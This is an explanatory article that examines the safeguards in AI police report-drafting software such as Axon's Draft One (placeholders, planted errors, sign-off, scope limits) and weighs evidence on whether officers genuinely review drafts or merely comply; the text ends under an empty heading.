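# Safeguards in AI Police Report-Drafting Software and Whether Officers Heed Them

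## How report-drafting software works and where its safeguards sit

Police report-drafting software turns the audio from an officer's body-worn camera into a written account of an incident. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) uses it to write a narrative, called the draft. The officer is responsible for reviewing the draft, which means reading all of it, comparing it with memory or footage, and correcting any errors. The officer then signs the text and submits it as the official record, called the final report.

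The best-documented product is Draft One, which Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, launched in April 2024 (Police Magazine, *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool*, 2024). A year later, Axon was piloting it with 326 police agencies, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Axon's own engineers (ASR is automatic speech recognition). Competing products in 2026 include Code Four and Motorola Solutions' Assisted Narrative. Adoption is uneven but continuing. In Michigan, for example, a small but growing number of departments use such tools, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

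### What a police report is used for

A police report is often the only official account of what happened. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2025) describes how the report is used throughout a criminal case. Prosecutors rely on it to decide what to charge, and judges rely on it to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. It also shapes plea bargains, motions to suppress evidence and trial strategy, and it can influence the sentence. A case may reach a courtroom many months after the incident, and an officer who has to testify will usually reread the report to refresh her memory, so she may repeat its errors under oath.

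Errors are especially important in misdemeanor and low-level felony cases. As Ferguson notes, these cases involve little further investigation and little or no grand jury action, so the officer's account may reach a plea negotiation largely untested. Axon suggests that agencies begin using Draft One on minor incidents. Many of these never lead to a prosecution, which is a fair reason to start there, but when one does, the report may not have been checked by anyone except the officer.

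### One incident, from recording to records system

In a hypothetical case, a hardware store clerk suspects a customer of trying to steal a cordless drill and calls the police. An officer arrives, talks to both of them, makes no arrest and leaves. Her camera records video and sound throughout.

When the officer stops recording, the camera sends the audio to Axon Evidence, Axon's online evidence store, where speech recognition turns it into a transcript. She can generate a draft about five minutes later, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). At this stage the software processes only sound, which is often poor. Kulkarni and colleagues list vehicle noise, radio chatter and bystanders' voices among the difficulties, and add that the transcript may attribute one person's words to another when several people talk at once.

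The officer then selects one or more recordings to base the draft on. The software labels files with bad audio as not recommended. She enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and picks a length, from around 200 words to 600–800. The software uses the first three entries to check whether the agency's settings permit a draft. Kulkarni and colleagues state that these entries are not used to write it. Axon withheld them from the model so that the draft would reflect the transcript and not contain conclusions about the suspect.

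The officer can then type or dictate notes to add what the recording missed. Since a release that Axon (2026) rolled out in April and May, the software also analyzes the transcript and displays questions for her, such as what she did and why. She can skip all of this. The model works any notes she adds into the narrative, but the system does not store them and records only that she supplied some. Anyone who later wants to know which sentences came from the recording and which from her notes will have to compare the text with the transcript.

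The language model writes the draft only after these steps, using the transcript and the officer's notes. If the agency uses Axon Records, the company's database for final reports, the model also receives whatever the officer has already entered in the report's other fields, which Axon recommends completing first. This is slightly at odds with the engineers' 2025 account. A report form normally has a field for the offense, so the model may receive from one screen information that Axon withheld from it on another.

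The officer sees a preview, which she can discard or insert into the report for editing. The recording and its transcript are available beside the text, so she can check a doubtful sentence against the source. However, she can play the video only if her user role has permission, which is off by default when an agency creates a new role. Until the agency turns it on, an officer in that role can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't watch the footage.

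When the officer has finished editing, she signs. If her agency uses Axon Records, she submits the report there for a supervisor to review. Otherwise, she copies the text into another company's records system. Axon's logs keep her name, the recordings she used, her entries about the incident and the statement she signed, but not her edits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in July 2025 that Axon's design prevented police chiefs and outside researchers from meaningfully auditing the tool. Axon has since built a feature, planned for December 2025, that retains the original draft for comparison with the final report. The feature is off unless the agency turns it on.

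### Does Draft One still work from audio alone?

In 2025, EFF described drafts as based only on the dialogue the camera had captured, without any processing of the video. This is still true of what the software takes from the camera. The May 2026 guide warns that a draft "cannot include information that was not spoken aloud" during the call, and the August 2026 release notes for Axon's evidence platform list nothing new for Draft One (Axon, 2026).

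The 2026 product can draw on an officer's notes as well as recorded audio, so the label "audio-only", which Axon uses in its product leaflet *Draft One*, is too narrow. In a newsletter from the third quarter of 2025, Axon (2025) suggested using the notes for things the officer saw or otherwise sensed, information that arrived after the event and the reasons behind a decision. An agency can also let officers generate a draft from notes alone, with no recording. Such a draft has no transcript, and unless footage exists elsewhere, the officer can check it only against memory.

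### Three kinds of error

Misheard speech is the simplest kind of error. In the hardware store example, the clerk says, "I didn't see him put it in his bag." If a door slams and the transcript omits the "n't", the draft wrongly describes the clerk as an eyewitness to theft. Attributing speech to the wrong person can do similar damage, such as turning the clerk's guess about what the customer intended into the customer's admission. The best-known real case comes from Heber City, Utah, where the police were testing Draft One and Code Four side by side. Drawing on local television reporting, SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts that *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television near the officer, and the resulting draft stated that the officer had turned into a frog. Speech recognition may have transcribed the film's words correctly, but the software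 treated them as part of the police call.

Omissions are harder to notice, especially when people saw something but didn't mention it. Suppose the customer holds up a receipt for the drill, and the officer looks at it and nods, but nobody mentions it aloud. The camera films the receipt, but it doesn't appear in the transcript, so the draft omits the most important fact in the incident. Axon advises officers to reduce this risk in the field by describing what they observe, explaining their decisions and repeating back what people tell them. This is sensible but not always practical. In a case that the Associated Press (2024) reported, Oklahoma City sergeant Matt Gilmore spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with a police dog, and the software drafted the account from the sounds and radio chatter that the microphone had picked up. Gilmore would have had to add anything he had seen but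 not said aloud. Reading the draft carefully does not solve the problem, because every sentence in it may be true and the officer would still have to remember the receipt or watch the footage to know it was missing.

The third kind of error is a plausible statement that nobody made. The draft of the drill incident might include the sentence "I advised the customer not to return to the store, and he stated that he understood." Officers often give such warnings, but the officer in this case gave none. AI researchers call this a hallucination. It happens because a language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, and what is likely in a police report is not always what happened. Axon says it has turned "creativity" off to prevent speculation and embellishment. In most language models, the setting that fits this description controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lowering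 it makes the output more predictable, but the output can still be false.

Plausible errors can be more dangerous than bizarre ones because reviewers are less likely to notice them. SmarterArticles, a blog with no test data of its own, argues that the frog was a safe error because no sergeant would approve it. It contrasts the frog with a report that says a suspect reached into his waistband when he actually reached toward it. The report's wording describes a man going for a gun, and nothing in the grammar or the story would alert a tired reader to the change.

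### Where the five controls sit

Vendors and agencies rely on five controls to get drafts reviewed, to warn the people who read the final report, or to keep the software away from serious cases. In Draft One they come into play in this order:

- The scope limit applies before any draft exists, and blocks the software if the officer's entries about the incident, the charge or an arrest fall into a category that the agency has excluded.
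- A placeholder is a bracketed gap, which Axon calls an INSERT statement, that the model writes where the transcript lacks a piece of information and that the officer must fill in or remove.
- A planted error is an absurd sentence that the software adds on purpose when the officer moves the draft from the preview into the report, and that she must find and delete before she can submit it.
- The sign-off comes at the end of editing, when the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report and believes it to be accurate.
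- The disclaimer is a line in the final report from which prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges can learn that AI helped to write it.

All five safeguards are built into the software, but agencies have more control over some than others. Placeholders and the sign-off are part of the ordinary workflow in the 2026 guide. An agency can reword the statement that officers sign, but the guide describes no setting for removing it. The scope limit is on by default for felonies and for incidents with an arrest, and an agency can lift it. Planted errors and the header or footer that would carry a disclaimer appear only if an administrator enables them, and officers can delete the header or footer text before they submit the report. Axon also offers an optional rule that requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, which the agency sets between 10 and 40 percent. The agency can have this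 rule block the report or only display a recommendation.

Departments can also set their own rules for using the software. They can order officers to watch the footage before signing, require supervisors to compare reports with recordings, or forbid AI drafts whenever an officer has used force. Heber City kept using AI after a draft said an officer had turned into a frog, but it added more review. The software does not alert anyone when an officer ignores such rules, so their effect depends on training, supervisors and whether anyone checks. A software setting, by contrast, applies to every report, but it can respond only to what an officer does on screen, such as choosing a menu entry, deleting a sentence or typing a name.

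Some rules are both set by agency policy and enforced by the software. When Draft One launched, Police Magazine relayed Axon's explanation of scope limits: the agency decides which reports are eligible, and the tool enforces that decision. However, enforcement depends on the officer's own account of the incident. If an officer enters a felony as a misdemeanor, by mistake or deliberately, the software has no classification of its own to compare with the entry, because Axon chose not to have it predict the incident type or the severity of the charge.

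## What counts as reviewing a draft

Review means reading, comparing and correcting the whole draft. Compliance is a lower standard. An officer complies by doing what the software requires before she can continue, such as filling a gap, deleting a sentence or typing her name. She can do all of this without reading the rest of the draft.

Review and compliance are easy to confuse because both usually involve changing the text. It helps to separate four acts:

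- Touching the text means making any change at all, from moving a comma to rewriting a paragraph. Software can detect this and can require it.
- Reading the whole draft leaves almost no trace. Software can time how long a draft stays open, but the officer may be on the phone meanwhile.
- Comparing the draft with memory happens in the officer's head. Comparing it with footage means playing the recording, which software could log.
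- Correcting the draft changes the text, but only someone who knows what happened can tell a correction from a change of wording.

In a study that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes, 92 senior officers judged 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones. A supervisor who can't tell whether AI drafted a report probably can't tell from the text whether the officer checked it.

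### Hard cases

Suppose the draft about the cordless drill is accurate. The officer reads it, compares it with what she remembers and finds nothing to fix. She has reviewed the draft without editing it. If her agency has set Axon's minimum-edit rule to block unedited reports, she will still have to change at least a tenth of the words.

An officer who rewrites half the draft in his own style but never asks whether any of it happened has not reviewed it, even if he read every line. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that doctors using AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, often reorganized and condensed the drafts, as well as revising apparent factual errors. A count of changed words would not separate these stylistic edits from the factual corrections.

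An officer may also read a draft carefully and find a detail she doesn't remember, as the Oklahoma City sergeant in the Associated Press story did. His draft included another officer's mention of the color of the suspects' car. He did not recall hearing it, yet he called the draft "100% accurate". He may well have been right, but he could not confirm that detail from memory and would have had to play the recording to review it. If an officer can't confirm a detail from memory or a recording, she should remove it or state where it came from.

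The officer has to check the draft against the recording or their own memory of the exchange, not just the transcript, because the draft may repeat a mistake in the transcript. If the transcript dropped the "n't" from the clerk's statement, the two would still match. The transcript also loses tone. Logan Seacrest of the R Street Institute, a think tank, points out in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* that software might misread a suspect's sarcastic compliance as full cooperation.

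### The vendors' argument, premise by premise

Axon's case for its safeguards rests on the officer. Noah Spitzer-Williams, the product manager for Draft One, explained in OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024) that the officer is in control the entire time and that placeholders also serve as a "proofreading check". Kulkarni and colleagues, who include Spitzer-Williams, add that having to edit the placeholders gives officers the opportunity and incentive to read the draft and change other things. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

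1. Every draft reaches an officer before it becomes a final report.
2. The controls make the officer read it.
3. An officer who reads the draft can spot its errors.
4. The officer corrects the errors she spots.
5. The officer remains answerable for the final report.

The argument allows for errors in the drafts. Officers who write reports unaided also forget and misremember things, so the final report only has to be as good as the one the officer would have written alone. Unlike most proofreaders, the officer reviewing the draft was also at the scene.

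The claim that every draft reaches an officer is plausible, since Draft One requires an officer to insert the text into a report and sign it. The main objection is that some drafts come from other tools. Dowd (2026), a retired police chief, describes a patrol officer writing a report at two in the morning while a sergeant waits for it, and warns that officers are experimenting with AI whether or not their departments have addressed it. A draft from a general-purpose chatbot also reaches an officer, but without any of the vendor's controls. An agency could match its logs of generated drafts to its final reports, although this would not reveal the use of outside tools.

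It is much less certain that the controls make officers read the draft. They require actions at particular points in the text, and an officer can perform these without reading the rest. EFF notes, for example, that officers can quickly delete placeholders. Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not be enough to make people check consistently. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. People may overstate how often they check, and "some of the time" is a low standard for police reports. A direct test would put a plausible false statement in a paragraph without a placeholder, then measure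 how many officers who complied with every control had found it. Recording how long officers spend on each draft would also help, since twenty seconds is too short to read 600 words.

A reader may also miss errors that are in plain sight. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. Those reviewers were assessing research and had no first-hand knowledge of it, so the result is weak evidence of how often police officers miss errors, but it does show that experts can miss a serious problem in a document they are assessing. To measure the rate for police, researchers would have to give officers drafts that describe incidents they attended and contain known errors, then count how many errors they catch.

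Officers may not correct every error they notice, because some errors help them. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, ACLU policy analyst Stanley (2024) raises the case of an officer who searches someone without legal grounds. If the camera picked up background speech that the officer never heard, the draft might include it and so supply a justification after the fact. The officer may notice this and have a strong incentive to leave it in. Investigators could detect this only by comparing the original draft, the final report and the recording, and perhaps by questioning the officer about what she heard at the time.

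The officer who signs a report remains answerable for it, at least formally, but accountability comes after the harm and depends on someone finding the error, which is unlikely in a minor case that ends in a quick plea. Being responsible also does not make a tired officer more attentive or improve their memory. Useful evidence would include how often agencies discover false statements in signed AI-assisted reports, what happens to the officers, and whether their later reports improve.

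### How errors survive: a worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Take 100 drafts, each containing one serious error:

| Step | Invented rate | Drafts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The draft contains a serious error | – | 100 |
| An officer opens and edits it | 90% | 90 |
| The officer reads it in full | 60% | 54 |
| The officer spots the error | 50% | 27 |

In this example, officers catch 27 errors and 73 remain in the final reports. This assumes that officers correct every error they spot and that those who only skim the draft spot none. The first assumption tends to overstate the number of corrections, and the second tends to understate it.

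An agency that checked only whether officers had edited their drafts would find that 90 percent had been edited and might be satisfied, although 63 of the 90 edited reports would still contain the error. Raising the editing rate to 100 percent, with the other rates unchanged, would increase the number of errors caught only from 27 to 30. If officers read every draft they edited, they would catch 45. If they read no more than before but spotted every error in what they read, they would catch 54. A control that leads officers to edit more drafts, but not to read more of them or check them better, therefore has little effect.

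The 73 percent is a share of faulty drafts. If one draft in twenty contained a serious error, the 100 faulty drafts would come from 2,000 drafts, and about 3.7 percent of all final reports would contain an error nobody had caught.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to accept something false, which *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) calls an error of commission, or to overlook a problem the machine missed, which it calls an error of omission. In the drill incident, an officer would make an error of commission by leaving in a warning she never gave, and an error of omission by not noticing that the receipt was missing.

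Researchers first described the bias in aviation, but an experiment with radiologists shows how large it can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The radiologists were judging images, so the percentages do not carry over to checking a narrative.

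People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This matters for police because the most reliable way to check a draft, replaying the footage, is also the most laborious.

Errors are easier to miss when they are rare. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the last forty drafts has good reason to expect nothing wrong in the next one, so she reads faster and needs a stronger signal before she stops. Psychologists use the term "prevalence effect" for people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. They established it in visual searches, and by 2013 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had found it in newly trained airport screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people labeling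 data. In one condition where 10 percent of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. If a drafting tool improves, officers could therefore see fewer errors but miss a larger share of them.

The error rate depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found a verified failure in 28 to 97 percent of sampled notes, depending on the standard. Many errors are also small. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use such tools, 44 percent reported finding errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation, but about half considered the errors insignificant or minor. An officer might see small mistakes often enough to feel that she is checking well, but rarely see one that could affect a case.

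### Can forced steps make people check?

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether making people stop and think helps them check AI-written text. They recruited 214 people online and gave them five writing tasks, such as tidying up council minutes or summarizing a news article. For each task, they saw the source material, an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a plausible error that carried over into the draft.

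Before giving their final feedback, 60 participants only clicked a "Proceed" button. The others had to identify an assumption behind the AI's plan, consider what would happen if a key step changed, or do both. The researchers counted accepting a faulty draft as overreliance. Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that considered a changed step, and the difference between those two groups was statistically significant. However, none of the exercises reduced overreliance significantly compared with the button alone. The first group's low overreliance is also hard to reconcile with a second analysis, adjusted for the task and participants' traits, in which people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who only clicked the button (odds ratio 0.45).

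The exercises were about the AI's plan, not the facts in its draft, so they did not test Axon's placeholders. The result is still a reason to doubt that a compulsory pause will make officers review a draft. Participants also considered the changed-step exercise more helpful, even though the group that did it overrelied on the AI the most, so officers' opinions of a safeguard may be a poor guide to whether it works.

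Other evidence is more favorable to human review. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined notes that six physicians wrote with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is encouraging, but it is only one error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. People can therefore correct machine-written records when they actually review them. The same paper cautions that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, even in controlled simulations.

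### Are officers set up to fail?

Stanley (2025), an ACLU analyst, argues in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers* that departments are setting a trap for their own officers. The software is sold as a way to save them work, but they can use it safely only by redoing much of that work. Errors are infrequent enough to make officers complacent, and when one causes harm, the officer who signed the report gets the blame. Kulkarni and colleagues report that users of Axon's system told the company it saved them about 22 minutes per report. An officer who replayed a half-hour recording in full would lose all the time saved.

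Stanley compares these officers to the pilots of American B-17 bombers in the Second World War. More than 400 of the planes were lost in nearly identical crash landings, which the military blamed on the pilots. A psychologist then found that the levers for the landing gear and the wing flaps looked the same and were close together, so exhausted pilots pulled the wrong one. Giving the levers different shapes almost eliminated the problem. Stanley concludes that police should not use AI to draft reports, but the bomber story is a better argument for redesigning the software than for banning it. Axon could reply that its forced edits are an attempt at such a redesign.

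The stronger reply is that officers, unlike the radiologists and the online volunteers, can draw on their own memory of the events. An officer who never warned the customer to stay away from the store has a good chance of noticing a sentence that says she did, especially if she reads the draft minutes after the call. This advantage shrinks by the end of a shift with several similar calls. It is weakest for routine details, because an officer who gives the same warning most days may easily believe she gave it this time.

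Reading the draft can also alter the memory that the officer needs to check it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information, and then took memory tests. The false information significantly impaired their memory of the incident. The researchers found that two safeguards, actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage, were largely effective. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, describes the protection from the same two safeguards as partial. The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer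 who was there may be harder to mislead.

Footage also has limits as a remedy. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) showed people body-camera footage, an officer's misleading report or both, and the magazine Discover reported that false reports could change what people remembered seeing in the footage. In a 2024 white paper, Stanley treats an officer's memory and the recording as separate pieces of evidence, and warns that a draft made from the recording can contaminate the memory, leaving only one.

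Recording an officer's memory before she sees any draft can help protect it. Stanley suggests that officers dictate their own account and let software transcribe and tidy it, with the audio kept. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, some products already work from the officer's account, which they collect through typed facts or a spoken interview. If the account is kept, the officer can check a doubtful sentence in the draft against what she recorded before reading it. Draft One's optional notes could serve the same purpose, since officers enter them before the draft appears, but the system does not store them.

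## Placeholders the officer must fill in or remove

Draft One uses placeholders for details that the transcript lacks, such as something the officer did or saw. They are part of the ordinary workflow, so officers see them even at agencies that have turned on none of the optional controls.

Axon published a sample draft about a traffic stop in March 2024 that contains two such placeholders. After the draft says that an officer stopped a silver Toyota for speeding in a school zone, it has "[INSERT method of speed determination]". After the driver hands over a license, it has "[INSERT observation of driver's license condition or any anomalies]". The officer will usually have little or nothing of note to enter for the second, but a court may well need the first, because a driver can dispute the speed and the recording may not show how the officer measured it.

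### Editing can mean deleting

Kulkarni and colleagues write that the system will not let an officer continue until she has edited every placeholder, and they present this as one of several steps that reduce automation bias. According to Axon's product description, however, she can do this either by adding information or by removing the placeholder. The software therefore accepts a report in which the missing information was never supplied, even though the company tells officers in its 2025 product card to "fill in the blanks".

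In the 2026 guide, Axon explains that clicking anywhere inside the brackets selects the whole placeholder, so that the officer can quickly type over it. As EFF has pointed out, she can press the delete key just as quickly. If she tries to submit a report with a placeholder still in it, she gets an error message. The guide doesn't describe any check on what she types instead, so "N/A" would presumably be enough to avoid the error.

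If the driver's license was unremarkable, the officer is right to delete the placeholder. A rule that required text would lead officers to write filler or, worse, invent observations. But when deletion is allowed, the software can't distinguish an officer who considered the question from one who ignored it.

EFF found in 2025 that Axon's logs do not record edits, so an agency may not be able to tell afterwards whether an officer filled in a placeholder or deleted it. Axon's newer option to keep the original draft should help. The model writes the placeholders, so the stored original should contain them, and a supervisor could compare it with the final report to see what the officer did with each one.

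### Two placeholders and a false sentence

Suppose the software produces this draft about the cordless drill:

> I responded to the hardware store and spoke with the clerk. [INSERT description of the checkout area]. The clerk reported seeing the customer put a cordless drill in his bag. The customer denied trying to steal the drill. [INSERT observations of the bag and its contents]. I made no arrest.

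The sentence about what the clerk saw is false, because the transcript has again dropped the "n't". An officer in a hurry deletes both placeholders:

> I responded to the hardware store and spoke with the clerk. The clerk reported seeing the customer put a cordless drill in his bag. The customer denied trying to steal the drill. I made no arrest.

No brackets remain, so the software lets the officer move on to the sign-off. She has met the placeholder requirement without reviewing anything, and the final report presents the clerk as an eyewitness to theft.

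A more careful officer fills in both gaps. For the first she writes, "The checkout is about ten feet from the exit." For the second she writes, "The drill was in the customer's bag, and he showed me a receipt for it." Her report is much better, because the receipt may settle the matter. But the false sentence about the clerk is still there. She may notice it while filling in the gaps, but the software does not require her to.

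### Why confident errors carry no mark

A placeholder marks information that the model has identified as missing. In the drill example, the transcript contains a complete statement from the clerk, so the model has no gap to mark. There is also no gap to mark when the transcript attributes one person's words to another, or when the model adds a plausible warning that the officer never gave.

A demonstration by police in Arvada, Colorado, produced two real errors of this kind. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* describes how an intern pretended to report a stolen car and Officer Craig Smith interviewed her for seven and a half minutes. Every paragraph of the draft ended with a placeholder, such as one for observations of the parking lot. Outside the placeholders, the draft gave the intern's invented surname as "Martinez", although she had spelled it out as "Martines", and changed the vape pen she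 had left in the car to a "bank pen".

Noise probably causes both gaps and errors that are hard to notice in the draft. A white paper by the ACLU (2024) cites customer reports, gathered by the trade publication IPVM, that Draft One performed worse in loud places and when radio chatter interrupted. The model may insert a placeholder where noise makes a word unintelligible, but if speech recognition substitutes a different word, the draft may read perfectly well.

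Officers may struggle to correct such substitutions from memory. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that mistakes in AI transcripts of victims' calls and interviews are unlikely to be fixed, because the officer won't remember the whole conversation and comparing the transcript with the audio takes a long time. The transcripts can be less accurate when the speaker has an unfamiliar accent or is crying. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried a tool that transcribed calls and drafted reports from them, and has stopped using it.

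Placeholders could even make errors stated as fact harder to spot, if officers treat the brackets as a complete list of what needs attention. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by giving officers the same faulty draft with and without placeholders and counting how many find the error. Axon compared the quality of reports written with and without the whole system, so its results can't show the effect of placeholders alone.

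### What placeholders do well

The best argument for placeholders is that they expose some omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a missing precedent, which leaves no trace in the document. Finding the precedent means redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do. A placeholder shows the reader that something may be missing. In the drill example, the question about the bag could remind the officer of a receipt that the camera's microphone could never have picked up.

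This works only for gaps the model can infer from the transcript. If nobody had mentioned a bag, the model would have been unlikely to insert a placeholder about one.

Placeholders can also get an officer to go through the draft, as Axon argues. In Arvada, Smith had to go to the end of every paragraph to deal with them. He caught both errors and finished editing the report to his satisfaction within ten minutes. That is encouraging, but he was showing the product to a reporter just after a short, simple interview. The spacing of the placeholders probably matters too. The 2026 guide says only that they appear "periodically", and an officer whose draft has them in the first and last paragraphs can skip the middle.

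The officer may fill a gap with something false. An officer who can't remember how she measured the Toyota's speed might write "radar" because that is what she normally uses. She could make the same mistake when writing unaided, but the placeholder is a little like a leading question because it shows her what kind of fact the report needs and where to put it.

Draft One now gives the officer questions to answer before it writes a draft. These replaced a general list of suggestions, which Axon's guide still described in March 2026. If the officer's answers fill gaps that would otherwise have become placeholders, the draft will have fewer places where she has to stop. Better questions could therefore make placeholders less useful as a proofreading check.

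### The Frederick bug

In July 2025, EFF reported that engineers had discovered a bug that let officers get around Draft One's guardrails on at least three occasions. Axon disclosed this to the police department in Frederick, Colorado, one of the product's first customers.

EFF links to the correspondence, titled "Re: Draft One guardrails issue". EFF does not say which guardrail failed, how long the bug lasted, whether the officers bypassed the guardrail deliberately, or whether all three cases happened in Frederick.

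These details would affect how serious the failure was. If the placeholder check had failed, a report could have reached a supervisor with brackets still in it, which would be embarrassing but easy to spot. If the sign-off had failed, the text would look normal. The log would show a request for a draft with no signature after it, but an abandoned draft would leave the same record. It is also unknown how many reports officers submitted while the bug existed, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the three cases.

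### Copying text out of Draft One

At an agency that uses Axon Records, the software checks for placeholders when the officer submits the report. She can edit until then, and the text goes straight into the official record. At an agency that uses another company's records system, the check has to happen earlier, when she copies the text out. Smith told Westword that he could not copy his draft until he had removed the brackets.

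Matthew Longshore, a spokesman for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers there typically copy the draft into Word, make the necessary changes there and then transfer the report to the records system. He offered this as reassurance that officers can't submit a draft directly.

It gives officers another chance to review the draft, but it puts Axon's controls before the main edit. An officer who plans to edit in Word has to clear the placeholders first. The quickest way is to delete them, which removes the reminders of what was missing just before she starts editing. She also has to sign, before editing, a statement that she has already made any necessary edits.

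Draft One can't detect whether the officer corrects the clerk's statement in Word, leaves it alone or introduces a new mistake. An agency could require officers to track changes in Word, which would record edits missing from Axon's logs, but only those made after the officer had dealt with the placeholders.

Axon's design gives officers a reason to copy their text early. At agencies that use other records systems, the edited text exists only in a browser tab, and the guide warns officers that closing the tab erases their edits. Axon says this prevents reports from being stored outside the agency's own records system.

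According to the guide, an officer can also copy pieces of up to 250 characters each, up to half the draft in total, before she has to sign. From a draft of 2,500 characters, she could copy five pieces, or roughly 200 words. The guide does not specify whether an unresolved placeholder elsewhere in the draft would stop her. She could also avoid the copying controls by retyping the text from the screen, though she would have to read it to do so.

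### Other ways to force a check

Vendors, researchers and critics have suggested other steps that might make officers review drafts. Each could still leave room for compliance without review:

| Step | Status in 2026 | How an officer could comply without reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Give her own account before seeing the draft | Optional in Draft One | Dictate one sentence, then accept the draft |
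| Follow links from the draft to the recording | Proposed; Draft One shows the transcript and recording beside the draft | Open the links without listening |
| Change a minimum share of the words | Optional in Draft One | Move a paragraph |
| Keep the draft open for a minimum time | Not among the settings in Axon's guide | Do something else while waiting |

Neither Axon's guides nor the research papers discussed here report testing any of these steps with police officers checking draft reports on their own incidents.

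Minimum edits are the most developed option. Axon sensibly does not count deleting a placeholder toward the minimum, but does count replacing it with new text. If the agency had set the rule to block unedited reports, the hurried officer in the drill example would have had to do more than delete two placeholders. The careful officer added 24 words to a 50-word draft, which should satisfy even the strictest threshold of 40 percent, so her report would pass even though it still contains the false sentence.

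The rule also counts moved and deleted words. In a 400-word draft with a 10 percent minimum, an officer could meet the requirement without correcting any facts by moving a 40-word paragraph from the beginning to the end or deleting 40 words that were true and important.

Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a feature the company is building that will compare an agency's drafts with its final reports and learn recurring preferences for style and formatting. It will keep only rules that appear in more than 60 percent of those pairs. Future drafts should need fewer cosmetic changes, so the remaining edits may better show whether officers are correcting facts. But officers at an agency with a minimum-edit rule will have fewer useful changes to make and may have to pad or rearrange accurate text to reach the threshold.

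An officer's own account would be a more useful check if Draft One required and kept it. A two-minute dictation would add time, but it would still be much quicker than writing a full report. The account would not include details the officer had already forgotten.

Links from each sentence to the recording would address the clerk's statement more directly. The officer could select the sentence, hear a few seconds of audio and notice the missing "n't". The guide describes no such links, so for now she has to find the passage herself.

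*From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police body-worn video, discusses tying AI outputs to specific segments of footage, which would let a prosecutor request the segment behind a disputed output. The paper criticizes the usual way of judging such tools, by whether people accept them and how much time they save, because neither measure shows whether the output matches the evidence.

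Automatic links would need checking. On audio with shouting or crowds, the paper reports F1 scores of only 37.8 to 49.7 for identifying events. F1 scores run up to 100 and penalize both missed events and false alarms. A link might therefore be least reliable in a chaotic incident, when the officer most needs it.

Even a perfect link would not help with the receipt, because the draft has no sentence about it to link from. The officer would have to remember the receipt, respond to a placeholder about it, or watch the video, and the 2026 guide describes no setting that requires her to play any of the video before she submits.

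## Nonsense sentences planted in the draft

An officer can find a placeholder by its brackets without reading the words around it, but a planted error is a complete sentence in ordinary type that she can recognize only by its meaning. Axon has offered this safeguard since 2024, when its product manager, Noah Spitzer-Williams, told OFFICER Magazine that the company could "sprinkle in obvious errors" for the officer to remove. In Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024), he said of Axon's checks in general that the company wanted to save officers time but also wanted enough "friction points" to stop them from breezing through.

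### What the setting does

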